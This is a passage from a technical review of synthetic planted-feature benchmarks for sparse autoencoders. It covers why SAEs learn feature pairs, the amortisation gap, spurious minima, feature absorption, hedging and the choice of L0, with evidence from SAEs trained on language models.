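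They then trained SAEs on the hidden activations, using an L1 penalty, five learning rates, five penalty weights and about 128 million samples per SAE. Most latents pointed between an x and a y, such as x₂ and y₁, instead of along one of the four planted directions, as a correct latent would. In the version with equal amplitudes, only one of the five training runs that Anders and colleagues show at one setting learned any planted feature. With independent amplitudes, the SAEs learned pairs even more consistently. Some runs with a high learning rate and a small penalty learned planted features, but other runs at the same settings learned pairs and had a lower loss.

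Two attempted remedies had limited success. The first added one-hot samples, so that features sometimes appeared alone in the SAE's input. When 75% of the samples were one-hot, each feature appeared alone with probability 0.1875 and each pair appeared with probability 0.0625. More of the best runs then found the planted features, but not reliably, and no learning rate or penalty weight worked consistently.

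The second was to penalize similarity between latent directions. A penalty on the signed cosine could not help, because the four pair directions are at the same angles to one another as the planted ones. With a penalty on the absolute cosine, some latents collapsed onto the same direction. Two identical latents at right angles to the other two add only 1 to the penalty. To reach an unused direction, one of them would have to pass through a position 45 degrees from the nearest axes, where the penalty is higher because its three absolute cosines add up to 2.12.

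### Why pairs have a lower penalty

The L1 penalty explains the preference for pairs. Suppose x₁ and y₁ have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are active with amplitude 1. Two latents with the planted directions each have an activation of 1, so L1 = 2 and L0 = 2. A single latent with the direction (x₁ + y₁)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so L1 ≈ 1.41 and L0 = 1.

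With independent amplitudes, one pair latent is usually not enough for a perfect reconstruction. If x₁ has amplitude 1 and y₁ has 0.5, a perfect reconstruction needs 1.06 units of the x₁y₁ latent and 0.35 units of the x₁y₂ latent, although y₂ is inactive. L0 is now 2 with either set of latents, but L1 is still lower for the pairs, at 1.41 against 1.5. In general, for amplitudes a and b, L1 is a + b with the planted directions and √2 times the larger amplitude with the pair directions.

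The table gives the average L1 for perfect reconstruction, with amplitudes uniform between 0 and 1.

| Samples | Latents with planted directions | Latents with pair directions |
|---|---|---|
| Two active, same amplitude | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two active, independent amplitudes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One active | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 75% with one active, 25% with two independent | 0.63 | 0.77 |

One-hot samples reverse the preference because a pair latent cannot represent a single feature with a low L1 penalty. By this calculation, the planted directions have the lower penalty once more than about 22% of samples are one-hot. SAEs still learned pairs when 75% of samples were one-hot, so imperfect training is a likelier cause than the L1 penalty. Till raised a similar point in the comments on the post. In the version with equal amplitudes, exact pair directions should have given the lowest loss, but few SAEs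 had reached them.

### Whether the pairs are wrong

One commenter considered the result a success for the SAE, arguing that it had found four directions that could represent all the data, even though the hidden activations contain no information about which set of directions the experimenters chose. A second commenter did the L1 calculation for equal amplitudes and argued that the diagonals were the natural directions in both versions because they were the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. But the variance is the same in every direction in both versions, so the L1 penalty is the better explanation.

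Evan Anders, who co-wrote the post, accepted the criticism of the equal-amplitude data, whose true features were not the ones the team had meant to plant. After another month of work, Anders doubted that two groups of one-hot features were the best way to study the problem, but still thought that learning different directions would matter in language models. If an SAE has separate latents for the word "the" in several contexts, it may be hard to recover a general feature for "the" from them.

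A low score against the planted features should be interpreted differently in the two versions. With equal amplitudes, every sample lies on one of four diagonal lines, so describing it by one active pair is complete and uses fewer latents than the planted description. There is then no reason in the data to prefer the planted features, and a low score against them reflects a flaw in the generator.

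With independent amplitudes, the activations fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted directions. The data therefore contain enough information to identify those directions, contrary to the first commenter's argument. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent coordinates, could recover them. The SAE misses them because its L1 penalty favors the diagonals.

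The size of the example also matters. Two groups of two features produce four pairs, so an SAE with four latents can have one for each feature or one for each pair. Two groups of ten would have 20 features but 100 pairs, with each feature active in 10% of samples and each pair in only 1%. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the planted features once the pairs were rare enough, but they did not test this in the post.

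### Training and testing with different numbers of active features

A bias that suits one level of interference can be wrong for another. Guo and colleagues treat interference in a wide network as random noise whose standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of active features. For 10,000 features, an average of 50 active and amplitudes between 0 and 2, the best threshold under their equations is about 2.4 standard deviations, and about 0.9% of inactive features exceed it by chance. If 200 features are active at test time, the noise doubles, so the same threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations and about 12% of inactive features exceed it.

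Guo and colleagues calculate that, for the same average number of active features per sample, the loss on stored features increases with the variance of that number. A generator that activates exactly k features in every sample therefore gives a slightly lower loss than one that switches features on independently.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tested SAEs on inputs with one or two active features, usually far fewer than in training. Its smallest setup used p = 0.2 and 10 to 100 features. With 100 features, a one-hot sample would occur about once in 200 million draws, and the SAEs were trained on only 15 million. The test activated two features separately and then together. If the SAE represents them independently, the combination should activate all the latents that either feature activates alone, and no others.

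Agreement was mostly between 0.8 and 1. With 50 or 100 features, the training data contained few or no samples this simple. With ten features, more than half of the training samples had one or two active features, yet agreement was lowest. In narrow SAEs, some latents that were active for a single feature switched off when the second was added. In a larger test with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, SAEs with far too few latents did poorly, and agreement rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features.

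These scores compare an SAE's latents only with one another, not with the planted features, so an SAE that activated the same latents for every input would have perfect agreement. *Beyond a Bag of Features* gives a similar warning about very narrow SAEs, some of which scored well in a further test with directions from a Gemma SAE.

A TopK SAE cannot pass this test in general, because its number of active latents is fixed. If k is 20, it activates 20 latents even for a one-hot sample that needs only one, and a latent that becomes active for an added feature has to replace another. The number of active latents (L0) also affects what an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with a range of L0 values on 50 planted features, including a version with only 40 dimensions, and found that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

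One-hot inputs can still be useful for probing a network trained on multi-hot data, as in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024).

New combinations of features can cause errors even when the number of active features stays the same. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) withheld some combinations of planted features from training and tested on those. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. A classifier meant to detect feature 1 can then rely partly on feature 2, and it fails when feature 1 appears with feature 3.

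They compared SAEs with sparse coding, which solves a new optimization problem for each sample instead of using a trained encoder. Given the planted directions, sparse coding produced outputs that could be classified with about 97% accuracy on the withheld combinations, with 50 to 10,000 features. Classifying SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over classifying the activation vectors directly.

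To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with sparse coding but kept its learned directions. This barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong. They also compared SAEs with an older method that alternates between sparse coding and updating the directions. With 100 features, up to ten active at once and 47 dimensions, the older method's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 samples. The SAEs did not match this method with any amount of data tested. But with 5,000 features, the older method also failed, and its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the planted ones.

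## The first generators made for sparse autoencoders

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture made one of the first data sets designed to test SAEs. An SAE can reconstruct its input well with directions that match no planted feature, so it was unclear whether training one would recover the right directions. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, the Conjecture team planted the directions too, so they could directly score how well an SAE recovered them.

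### Random directions and unequal frequencies

Their generator has four steps.

1. Draw 512 directions at random from the unit sphere in 256 dimensions.
2. Draw 512 correlated random numbers, one per feature. Shrink them exponentially along the list, so that later features are rarer, and rescale them so that five features are active on average. These numbers are the features' probabilities.
3. Switch each feature on or off with its probability.
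4. Draw an amplitude between 0 and 1 for each active feature, and add everything up.

The data set had about 15 million samples, according to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a plain-language guide to the work.

The correlations are weaker than they sound because only the probabilities are correlated, as one of the team confirmed to a reader. For any given set of probabilities, the switches are independent. Suppose two features both have a probability of 0.02 in half of the draws and 0 in the other half. They fire together twice as often as chance would predict, but each fires in only 2% of the draws in which the other fires.

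Another reader asked why the team had not trained a network like the one in Toy Models of Superposition to produce the directions. The team answered that such a network spreads its features almost as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions do nearly the same. Using random directions also meant they didn't have to train a potentially very large matrix. The numbers partly support the claim about spacing. The typical cosine between two random directions is 0.063 here, while the best possible arrangement of 512 directions would lower it to 0.044. But random directions are chosen without regard to which features occur together, whereas a trained network places mutually exclusive features opposite each other. After the discussion, the team was less confident in their choice.

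Readers also thought that two features per dimension was too few. With five active features, interference typically shifts the reading of an inactive feature by only about 0.08, while the average amplitude is 0.5. In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the ratio to eight in *Minor sparse coding update* and replaced the exponential decay with a power law. They kept 512 features, which implies 64 dimensions and twice the interference for the same number of active features.

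Even the original version was more varied than some other tests at the time. Tristan Hume, who co-wrote Toy Models of Superposition, commented that Anthropic had only tried synthetic data with uncorrelated, equally frequent features.

### Choosing the penalty and the number of latents

The Conjecture SAE had a ReLU encoder and unit-length decoder directions. For D dimensions and J latents, its loss was

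loss = ‖x − x̂‖² / D + α Σⱼ |zⱼ| / J.

Because the team knew the planted features, they could set J to 512 and choose α by the MMCS. Values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3 recovered the planted directions. At lower values, the SAE could learn the wrong directions and still reconstruct the data well, so reconstruction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

Multiplying this loss by D gives the standard SAE loss with λ = αD/J, which is α/2 here. At α = 0.3, a latent with exactly the right direction therefore outputs 0.075 too little when its feature is active alone. It also misses the 7.5% of firings with an amplitude below 0.075, and neither error affects the MMCS.

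SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as planted features recovered nearly all the features, although the MMCS fell slowly as the number of latents grew. Larger SAEs also needed a larger α, at least partly because the penalty is an average over latents, so doubling J halves λ unless α doubles too. One commenter had found the need for a larger α puzzling, reasoning that adding useless latents should not change the best penalty.

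Nobody knows the number of features in a real network, so the team looked for signs of a good setting that they could check without it. They found three in the planted data. Dead latents, which never activate, appeared only when the penalty or the dictionary was too large. The loss also hardly changed across a range of penalties. Finally, SAEs of different sizes learned similar directions when the settings were right, which the team attributed to there being many wrong dictionaries but only one right one.

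These signs were inconclusive for a language model with 31 million parameters. Even SAEs with about 100,000 latents had no dead ones, and the similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. The team could not tell whether the model had that many features, the SAEs needed more training, or the planted data lacked something important.

*Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* also disputes the similarity test on the planted data. An SAE with only half as many latents as planted features seems to have the highest similarity. The guide suggests that small SAEs learn the most common features first, so they agree with larger SAEs despite being incomplete. Peng and colleagues later proved that this order holds under certain conditions. If the guide's explanation is correct, the generator's unequal frequencies made a dictionary that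 was too small appear to be the right size.

The original code was proprietary. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports a replication of the planted-data results with open code and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

### The same design with groups of features

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) based a training method on agreement between SAEs. They kept the 512 features and 256 dimensions for their synthetic data but divided the features into 12 groups. Feature j has a weight of 0.99ʲ. For each sample, the generator picks one group at random and then three features from it, with higher-weight features more likely to be picked. Features from different groups therefore never occur together.

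The settings don't match this description, however. Marks and colleagues also report 36 active features and use TopK SAEs with k = 36. That would fit a generator that picks three features from every group, but then the groups would not make any features occur together more often. If only one group is active, the SAE has to use 36 latents for three features, and an incorrect L0 can itself cause an SAE to learn incorrect features.

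On either reading, most of the decay in frequency disappears. The first feature has about 170 times the weight of the last, but a feature's weight matters only relative to the others in its group of roughly 43, where weights differ by a factor of at most about 1.5. If all groups are equally likely, the frequencies across all features differ by a similarly small factor.

Marks and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on 100 million samples. The more closely a latent resembled one in the other SAE, the closer it tended to be to a planted feature (correlation 0.625). But each SAE typically had about 15 latents that matched the other SAE well and the planted features poorly. Two SAEs can therefore learn the same wrong direction, which weakens the Conjecture team's argument that there is only one way to be right.

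These misleading latents were rarely active. Some runs had only about five of them, although nothing had changed except the random starting weights. Restarting SAEs that had too many inactive latents reliably produced this better outcome. Penalizing differences between the two dictionaries eliminated the cluster and brought the SAEs closer to the planted features.

### Learning directions and reading coefficients

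An SAE has to learn the feature directions and determine which features are active in each sample, and how strongly. O'Neill and colleagues tested these two tasks separately. In their main experiments, each sample has eight dimensions and combines exactly K = 3 of 16 features, with normally distributed coefficients.

An SAE's ReLU encoder reads the coefficients in a single step, whereas sparse coding optimizes them separately for each sample. O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between the best results of the two approaches the amortisation gap, and prove that it cannot be zero under these conditions:

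- There are more features than dimensions.
- Any combination of up to K features can occur, with K at least 2.
- There are enough dimensions, roughly K log(N/K), for an ideal method to recover the coefficients.

The proof is short. For positive coefficients, it runs as follows.

1. If only feature i is active, latent i has to output its coefficient. If only another feature j is active, latent i has to output zero, so its value before the ReLU must be zero or negative.
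2. If both are active, their contributions to latent i add up before the ReLU. Latent i still has to output the coefficient of feature i, so the contribution of feature j must be exactly zero.
3. This applies to every pair. The N × N matrix of contributions from features to latents therefore has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, which gives it rank N. But every contribution passes through the D-dimensional activation vector, so the rank cannot exceed D. Since D is smaller than N, this is a contradiction.

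A network could store any number of one-hot features on a circle because features that are never active together don't have to meet this condition (step 2).

The theorem is about perfect recovery of every possible sample and does not measure the size or frequency of errors. O'Neill and colleagues point out that, according to earlier work, a one-step encoder close to the right dictionary can find the active features in most randomly drawn samples. The theorem also does not apply to encoders with several layers.

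To measure the gap, they compared the SAE with sparse coding and with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), here an encoder with an additional hidden layer. They also tested an SAE whose learned directions stay fixed while an optimizer finds the coefficients for each sample. In a variant of the generator, a Zipf distribution makes some features more frequent and stronger than others. The table gives the main results as approximate MCC scores for both versions.

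| What the method receives | Comparison with equal frequencies | MCC, equal | MCC, Zipf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors and planted coefficients | widest MLP about 0.1 above the SAE | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Activation vectors and planted directions | MLP nearly 10% above the SAE, optimization for each sample best | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Activation vectors only | sparse coding over 10% above the others at reading coefficients | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

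When the methods received only activation vectors, both the MLP and sparse coding also learned the directions about 10% better than the SAE. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the MLP's advantage in predicting known coefficients was slightly larger.

The Zipf results show why it helps to separate the tasks. Scores rose when the methods received the planted coefficients or directions, and fell when they received neither. Reading the coefficients had therefore not become harder, so the likely difficulty was learning the directions. If probability weights and amplitudes are both proportional to 1/rank, the most common feature adds more than 2,000 times as much variance as the rarest. The methods also had to learn all 16 directions from only 1,024 training samples.

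The sizes of these gaps depend partly on the software. O'Neill and colleagues describe their implementations as far from optimal, and an established sparse coding algorithm did considerably better than all of them. The test with known coefficients is the clearest evidence about the encoder because it involves no dictionary learning. Sparse coding also outperformed the SAE by more in settings where theory predicts that recovery is possible, as one would expect if the encoder was the limiting factor.

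### When the data determine the features

A better encoder cannot help if several sets of features explain the data equally well. Suppose first that the directions are known. If two different sets of coefficients, each with at most K nonzero values, produced the same activation vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero. With random directions, this is practically impossible as long as 2K is no larger than D. The main generator of O'Neill and colleagues meets this condition, with 2K = 6 and D = 8.

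If the directions are unknown, sparsity can reveal them. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives an example with three features in three dimensions, of which at most two are active in each sample. All samples lie on three planes, one for each pair of features, and each feature's direction is the line where two of the planes meet. The same reasoning does not work for larger generators. With five of 512 features active, there are about 290 billion combinations, and 15 million samples can include only a tiny fraction of them.

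In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied when the planted dictionary and coefficients are a local minimum of an L1 criterion, meaning that no slightly different dictionary can reproduce the same data with smaller coefficients overall. They derived conditions for general dictionaries, and then for bases, which have as many directions as dimensions. For coefficients from the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, they proved that a basis meets the conditions with high probability if its directions overlap little enough.

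That last result does not cover superposition, where there are more directions than dimensions. It is also only local, so a very different dictionary might have a lower L1 penalty. In the data with two groups of one-hot features, for example, the pair directions had a lower penalty than the planted ones.

### Wrong solutions with low or stable loss

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, approximate the reconstruction loss by counting only one-hot samples. This approximate loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each planted direction when it appears alone, even if none of the SAE's latents match a planted direction.

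A simple case is a plane with two planted features, one along the horizontal axis and one along the vertical. Four latents that point in both directions along the two diagonals can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, because on each diagonal one latent encodes the positive values and the other encodes the negative ones. The data still determine the planted features, since every one-hot sample lies along one of the axes, but the reconstruction loss is no lower for the planted directions than for the diagonals. An L1 penalty would be lower for the planted directions on one-hot samples, as in the data with two groups of features. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct these samples only by using the planted directions.

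Training can also settle on a solution with a higher loss than the planted one. Tang and colleagues give an example with the same two features and an SAE with two latents, where only the stronger latent can be active. The first latent activates with value 1 for either feature and outputs the vector (½, ½), while the second is dead. Each feature then has a squared error of ½, so the total is 1 instead of 0. But the loss can't be reduced by any change to the decoder alone or any small change to the encoder alone. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum and prove that such solutions are common.

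Real training updates the encoder and decoder together, so it does not necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum. In this example, the first latent can rotate towards either feature, but the loss stays at exactly 1 as long as the second latent is dead. Reviving dead latents is therefore a natural remedy. When Tang and colleagues did this in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE reached a lower final loss.

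The theory applies to very sparse data. The error of the one-hot approximation can reach (Np)² times the largest squared error on any sample, so the approximation is informative only if Np, the average number of active features, is well below 1. Tang and colleagues' own benchmark has 1,000 features, each active with probability 0.01, so ten are active on average and only about one sample in 2,300 is one-hot. The theory therefore cannot directly explain the results on that benchmark.

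### Three causes of a miss

When an SAE misses a planted feature, there are three possible causes. Because the experimenter knows the planted directions, each has its own check.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The data do not determine the feature | Look for other directions that explain the same samples equally well with equally few active features |
| The encoder cannot read the feature | Fix the decoder at the planted directions, train only the encoder, and compare it with optimization for each sample |
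| Training stops at a wrong solution | Start another SAE at the planted directions and compare its final loss with that of the original |

If the SAE that starts at the planted directions stays there and reaches a lower loss than the original SAE, the original got stuck in a worse solution, and more training runs or reviving dead latents might help. If it instead moves away from the planted directions as its loss falls, other directions give a lower loss, and better optimization would not recover the features.

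One method's success can also rule out an explanation for another's failure. In the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, with 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents, a TopK SAE matched 84.9% of the planted features with a similarity above 0.95, while a ReLU SAE matched none. The ReLU SAE's average best similarity was 0.205, barely above the 0.15 or so that 16,000 random directions would reach. The TopK result shows that the data contain enough information to find most of the features, so the ReLU SAE must have failed for another reason. An unsuitable L1 penalty is one possibility, since the Conjecture SAEs recovered their planted features only within a certain range of penalties.

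Training seems to have caused the misleading latents in the experiments of Marks and colleagues. The number of these latents varied from about five to about 15 between runs with the same settings, and restarting training helped, which it could not have done if the data or the type of encoder had been the cause.

Causes can also combine, because a decoder learns its directions from the encoder's coefficients. When O'Neill and colleagues gave their methods only activation vectors, optimizing the coefficients after training barely changed the SAE's MCC. Sparse coding, which optimized the coefficients throughout training, scored over 10% higher.

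## Correlated and nested features

Most of the generators so far switch features on independently, but features in language often depend on each other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. David Chanin and several co-authors built small data sets to isolate how this dependence affects SAEs. In most of them, the planted directions are at right angles, so interference between features cannot explain the SAEs' errors.

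### Nested features and absorption

Two features are nested if one, the child, can be active only when the other, the parent, is active. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues planted four features of amplitude 1 in 50 dimensions. The parent had a frequency of 0.25, and the other three each had a frequency of 0.05. They used 100 million samples to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty.

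The SAE recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent. One of the rarer features (the child) was then made to fire only when another (the parent) fired, with its overall frequency unchanged. With this change, the SAE showed absorption, in which the parent's latent stayed off whenever the child was active, and the child's latent output the sum of both features' directions.

| Sample | Frequency | Active latents with the planted directions | Active latents after absorption |
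|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | none | none |
| Parent alone | 0.20 | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | parent and child | child, which writes both |

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let d₁ be the parent's direction and d₂ the child's. The parent's latent reads d₁ − δd₂ and writes d₁, while the child's latent reads d₂ and writes d₂ + δd₁. At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and at δ = 1 it is complete. If both features are active, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's has an activation of 1, so the output is

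(1 − δ)d₁ + (d₂ + δd₁) = d₁ + d₂.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average L1 is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

This calculation ignores the length of the child's decoder direction, which grows to √2. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the child's activation grows instead, and the average L1 is 0.27, still below 0.30. No other dictionary with unit-length directions could have a lower average L1 on these samples, because the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct.

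Absorption is easy to miss in the scores. Explained variance is 1, and the child's latent fires in exactly the right samples. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the planted one, but the MMCS over all four features is 0.93. The parent's latent has the right direction and perfect precision, and its missing firings lower only its recall, to 0.8.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation. Dictionary learning tends to keep a feature stable if switching it off doesn't change the range of values the other features can take. Nested features violate this condition because switching off the parent forces the child to zero.

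### Partial absorption and harder data

With less regular data, absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's amplitude, the child's latent always contributed about 0.78 units of the parent, and the parent's latent supplied the rest, with an activation of 0.22 when the parent's amplitude was 1 and 0 when it was 0.75. In another variant, 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent, and the parent's latent had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were active. An earlier forum post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, reports that absorption with imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

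The team also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE. This type keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between samples and k is their average. The data had 12 features: a parent with frequency 0.4, a child active in 60% of the parent's samples, and ten independent features, each with frequency 0.15. The planted L0 was therefore 2.14, but k was 2. With absorption, an L0 of 1.9 is enough for perfect reconstruction, so this choice of k favored absorption. The test does not show whether absorption would also occur with k at or above 2.14.

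Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different outcome, in which several active children collapse into one shared direction. With a penalty of λ per active latent, k active children cost kλ if each has its own latent. A single shared latent costs λ, plus an error of α² for each child's distinctive part, where α is the size of that part. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

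λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For two children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. In synthetic tests, the formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 settings.

Training may not reach absorption even when absorption has a lower loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 possible parent-child pairs. None of 200 training runs recovered all the features, and none produced a latent that merged a pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their density of active units was 10 to 28 times the planted density. Doubling the training time in one setting did not help.

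The SAEs failed just as badly when no pairs were nested, so nesting was not the main problem. Nesting a child in this generator also lowers its frequency from 1/32 to 1/1,024, so even a clear effect of nesting could have come from the child's rarity. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the child's frequency at 0.05.

### Correlated features and hedging

One possible remedy for absorption is to tie the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent reads the same direction it writes. The parent's latent then cannot read d₁ − d₂ while writing d₁. This worked in small tests, but tied SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, traced the problem to SAEs having fewer latents than there are features.

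In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the smallest such case, with two features and one latent. Both features had amplitude 1, and their directions were at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 had a frequency of 0.25. Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

Squared error leads to a different answer. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The best output for a group of samples is their average. Let q₁ be the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is, and q₀ the probability that it is active when feature 1 is not. The best outputs are then d₁ + q₁d₂ with feature 1 and q₀d₂ without it. The decoder bias supplies q₀d₂ in every sample, so the latent has to write the difference:

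d₁ + (q₁ − q₀)d₂

The latent therefore includes part of feature 2 whenever the two features are correlated. The experiments had the same pattern:

| Co-occurrence rule | q₁ | q₀ | Predicted share of d₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none in the latent, 0.2 in the bias |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter as much d₂ as d₁ |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
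| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative, even with a stronger penalty |

This mixing is called hedging. The nested result exceeds 0.2 because the latent can also fire more strongly when both features are active. For a tied latent without a bias, at an angle θ from d₁, the squared error is

p₁ sin²θ + p₁₂(1 − sin 2θ),

where p₁ is the probability that the parent is active alone and p₁₂ the probability that both are active. For a small θ, the cost on samples with the parent alone is only about p₁θ², while the gain on samples with both is about 2p₁₂θ. Some mixing therefore always reduces the error. The minimum is at tan 2θ = 2p₁₂/p₁. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₁₂ = 0.05, the latent should contain 0.24 times as much d₂ as d₁, close to the observed quarter.

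Adding a second latent eliminated hedging for both positively and negatively correlated features, even with a weak L1 penalty, so correlation alone did not cause the hedging. But if the features are nested, the second latent makes absorption possible, so widening an SAE can reduce hedging and increase absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption by adding reconstruction losses for small groups of latents, which must rebuild the input without the other latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on a planted tree of features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree, while a standard SAE mixed parent and child features. But each small group is a narrow SAE, so it mixes correlated features in the same latent, an error called hedging.

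Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors. They planted a parent feature active in 25% of samples and three child features, each active in 15% of the parent's samples. Giving the inner group's loss a weight of 0.25 almost eliminated both errors, but they had initialized the SAE at the correct solution. The result depended on the children having equal frequencies. When the children were active in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single weight worked for all three.

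### An incorrect number of active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix correlated features if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tested this with five features in 20 dimensions, each with a frequency of 0.4, so the planted L0 (the mean number of active features) was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of feature 0 but not of one another's features, even though training started from the correct solution. Reversing the correlation made these components negative, and removing it eliminated them.

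The mechanism resembles hedging. When a feature is active but its latent cannot fire, another latent can reduce the error by adding part of that feature to the reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* proves that, if this can happen, the planted directions are not a local minimum of the squared error. The proof assumes a tied SAE without biases, in which adding a positive component always reduces the error. It therefore does not explain the negative components, or why uncorrelated features are not mixed. The hedging calculation explains both, because it includes a bias that accounts for the average.

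A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations and a planted L0 of 11. The reported frequencies, which fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05, add up to 9.9. They would add up to 11 if the highest were about 0.39, so 0.345 may be a misprint.

| SAE's L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes features, especially those for common features |
| 11 | all planted directions learned |
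| 18 | some latents mix features, but many are correct |

With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the planted directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. SAEs that started with an L0 of 2 kept many wrong directions even after gradually moving to 11, while those that started at 20 recovered.

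The paper proposes using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of latent directions to detect a wrong L0 without knowing the planted features. If two latents both contain a component of 0.3 from the same third feature, their cosine is 0.09 instead of 0. The average was lowest at an L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed at roughly 11 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the combined frequency of the 25 most common features.

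The generator favors this method because its planted directions are at right angles or overlap at random. If related features have similar directions, as in the networks Prieto and colleagues trained on word co-occurrence, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest average similarity.

### Evidence from language models

Absorption has the most direct evidence in language models, because the spelling of each word is known. *A is for Absorption* examined public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe trained to detect the initial S.

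Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

They then counted similar cases across hundreds of SAEs, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and found absorption in every one. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

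There was no such answer key for hedging, so *Feature Hedging* added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's. The researchers measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions and subtracted their movement along random ones. The result was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for larger SAEs, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one example, a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link CSS files, lost the largest component to a new latent for CSS files in web pages. This fits hedging, but the planted tests provide stronger evidence for the cause.

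The evidence for a wrong L0 is also indirect. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average similarity between latents rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classification with a few latents also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which *Sparse but Wrong* considers too low. But for one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

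### Whether the planted features are still the right answer

In the simplest nested data, absorption is arguably not an error. The parent and child produce only three vectors: 0, d₁ and d₁ + d₂. An experimenter could have planted two mutually exclusive features instead, one with direction d₁ and frequency 0.20 and the other with direction d₁ + d₂ and frequency 0.05. The samples would be identical, and the absorbed solution would get a perfect score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the only correct one.

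*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) evaluates SAEs by how many bits their activations require. This measure favors absorption only if each latent is encoded separately, without using the dependencies between them. Encoded that way, the planted features take 1.10 bits per sample and the absorbed ones 1.01. But the planted features take 0.99 bits if the child is recorded only when the parent is active, and the absorbed latents take the same if the code uses the fact that they are never active together.

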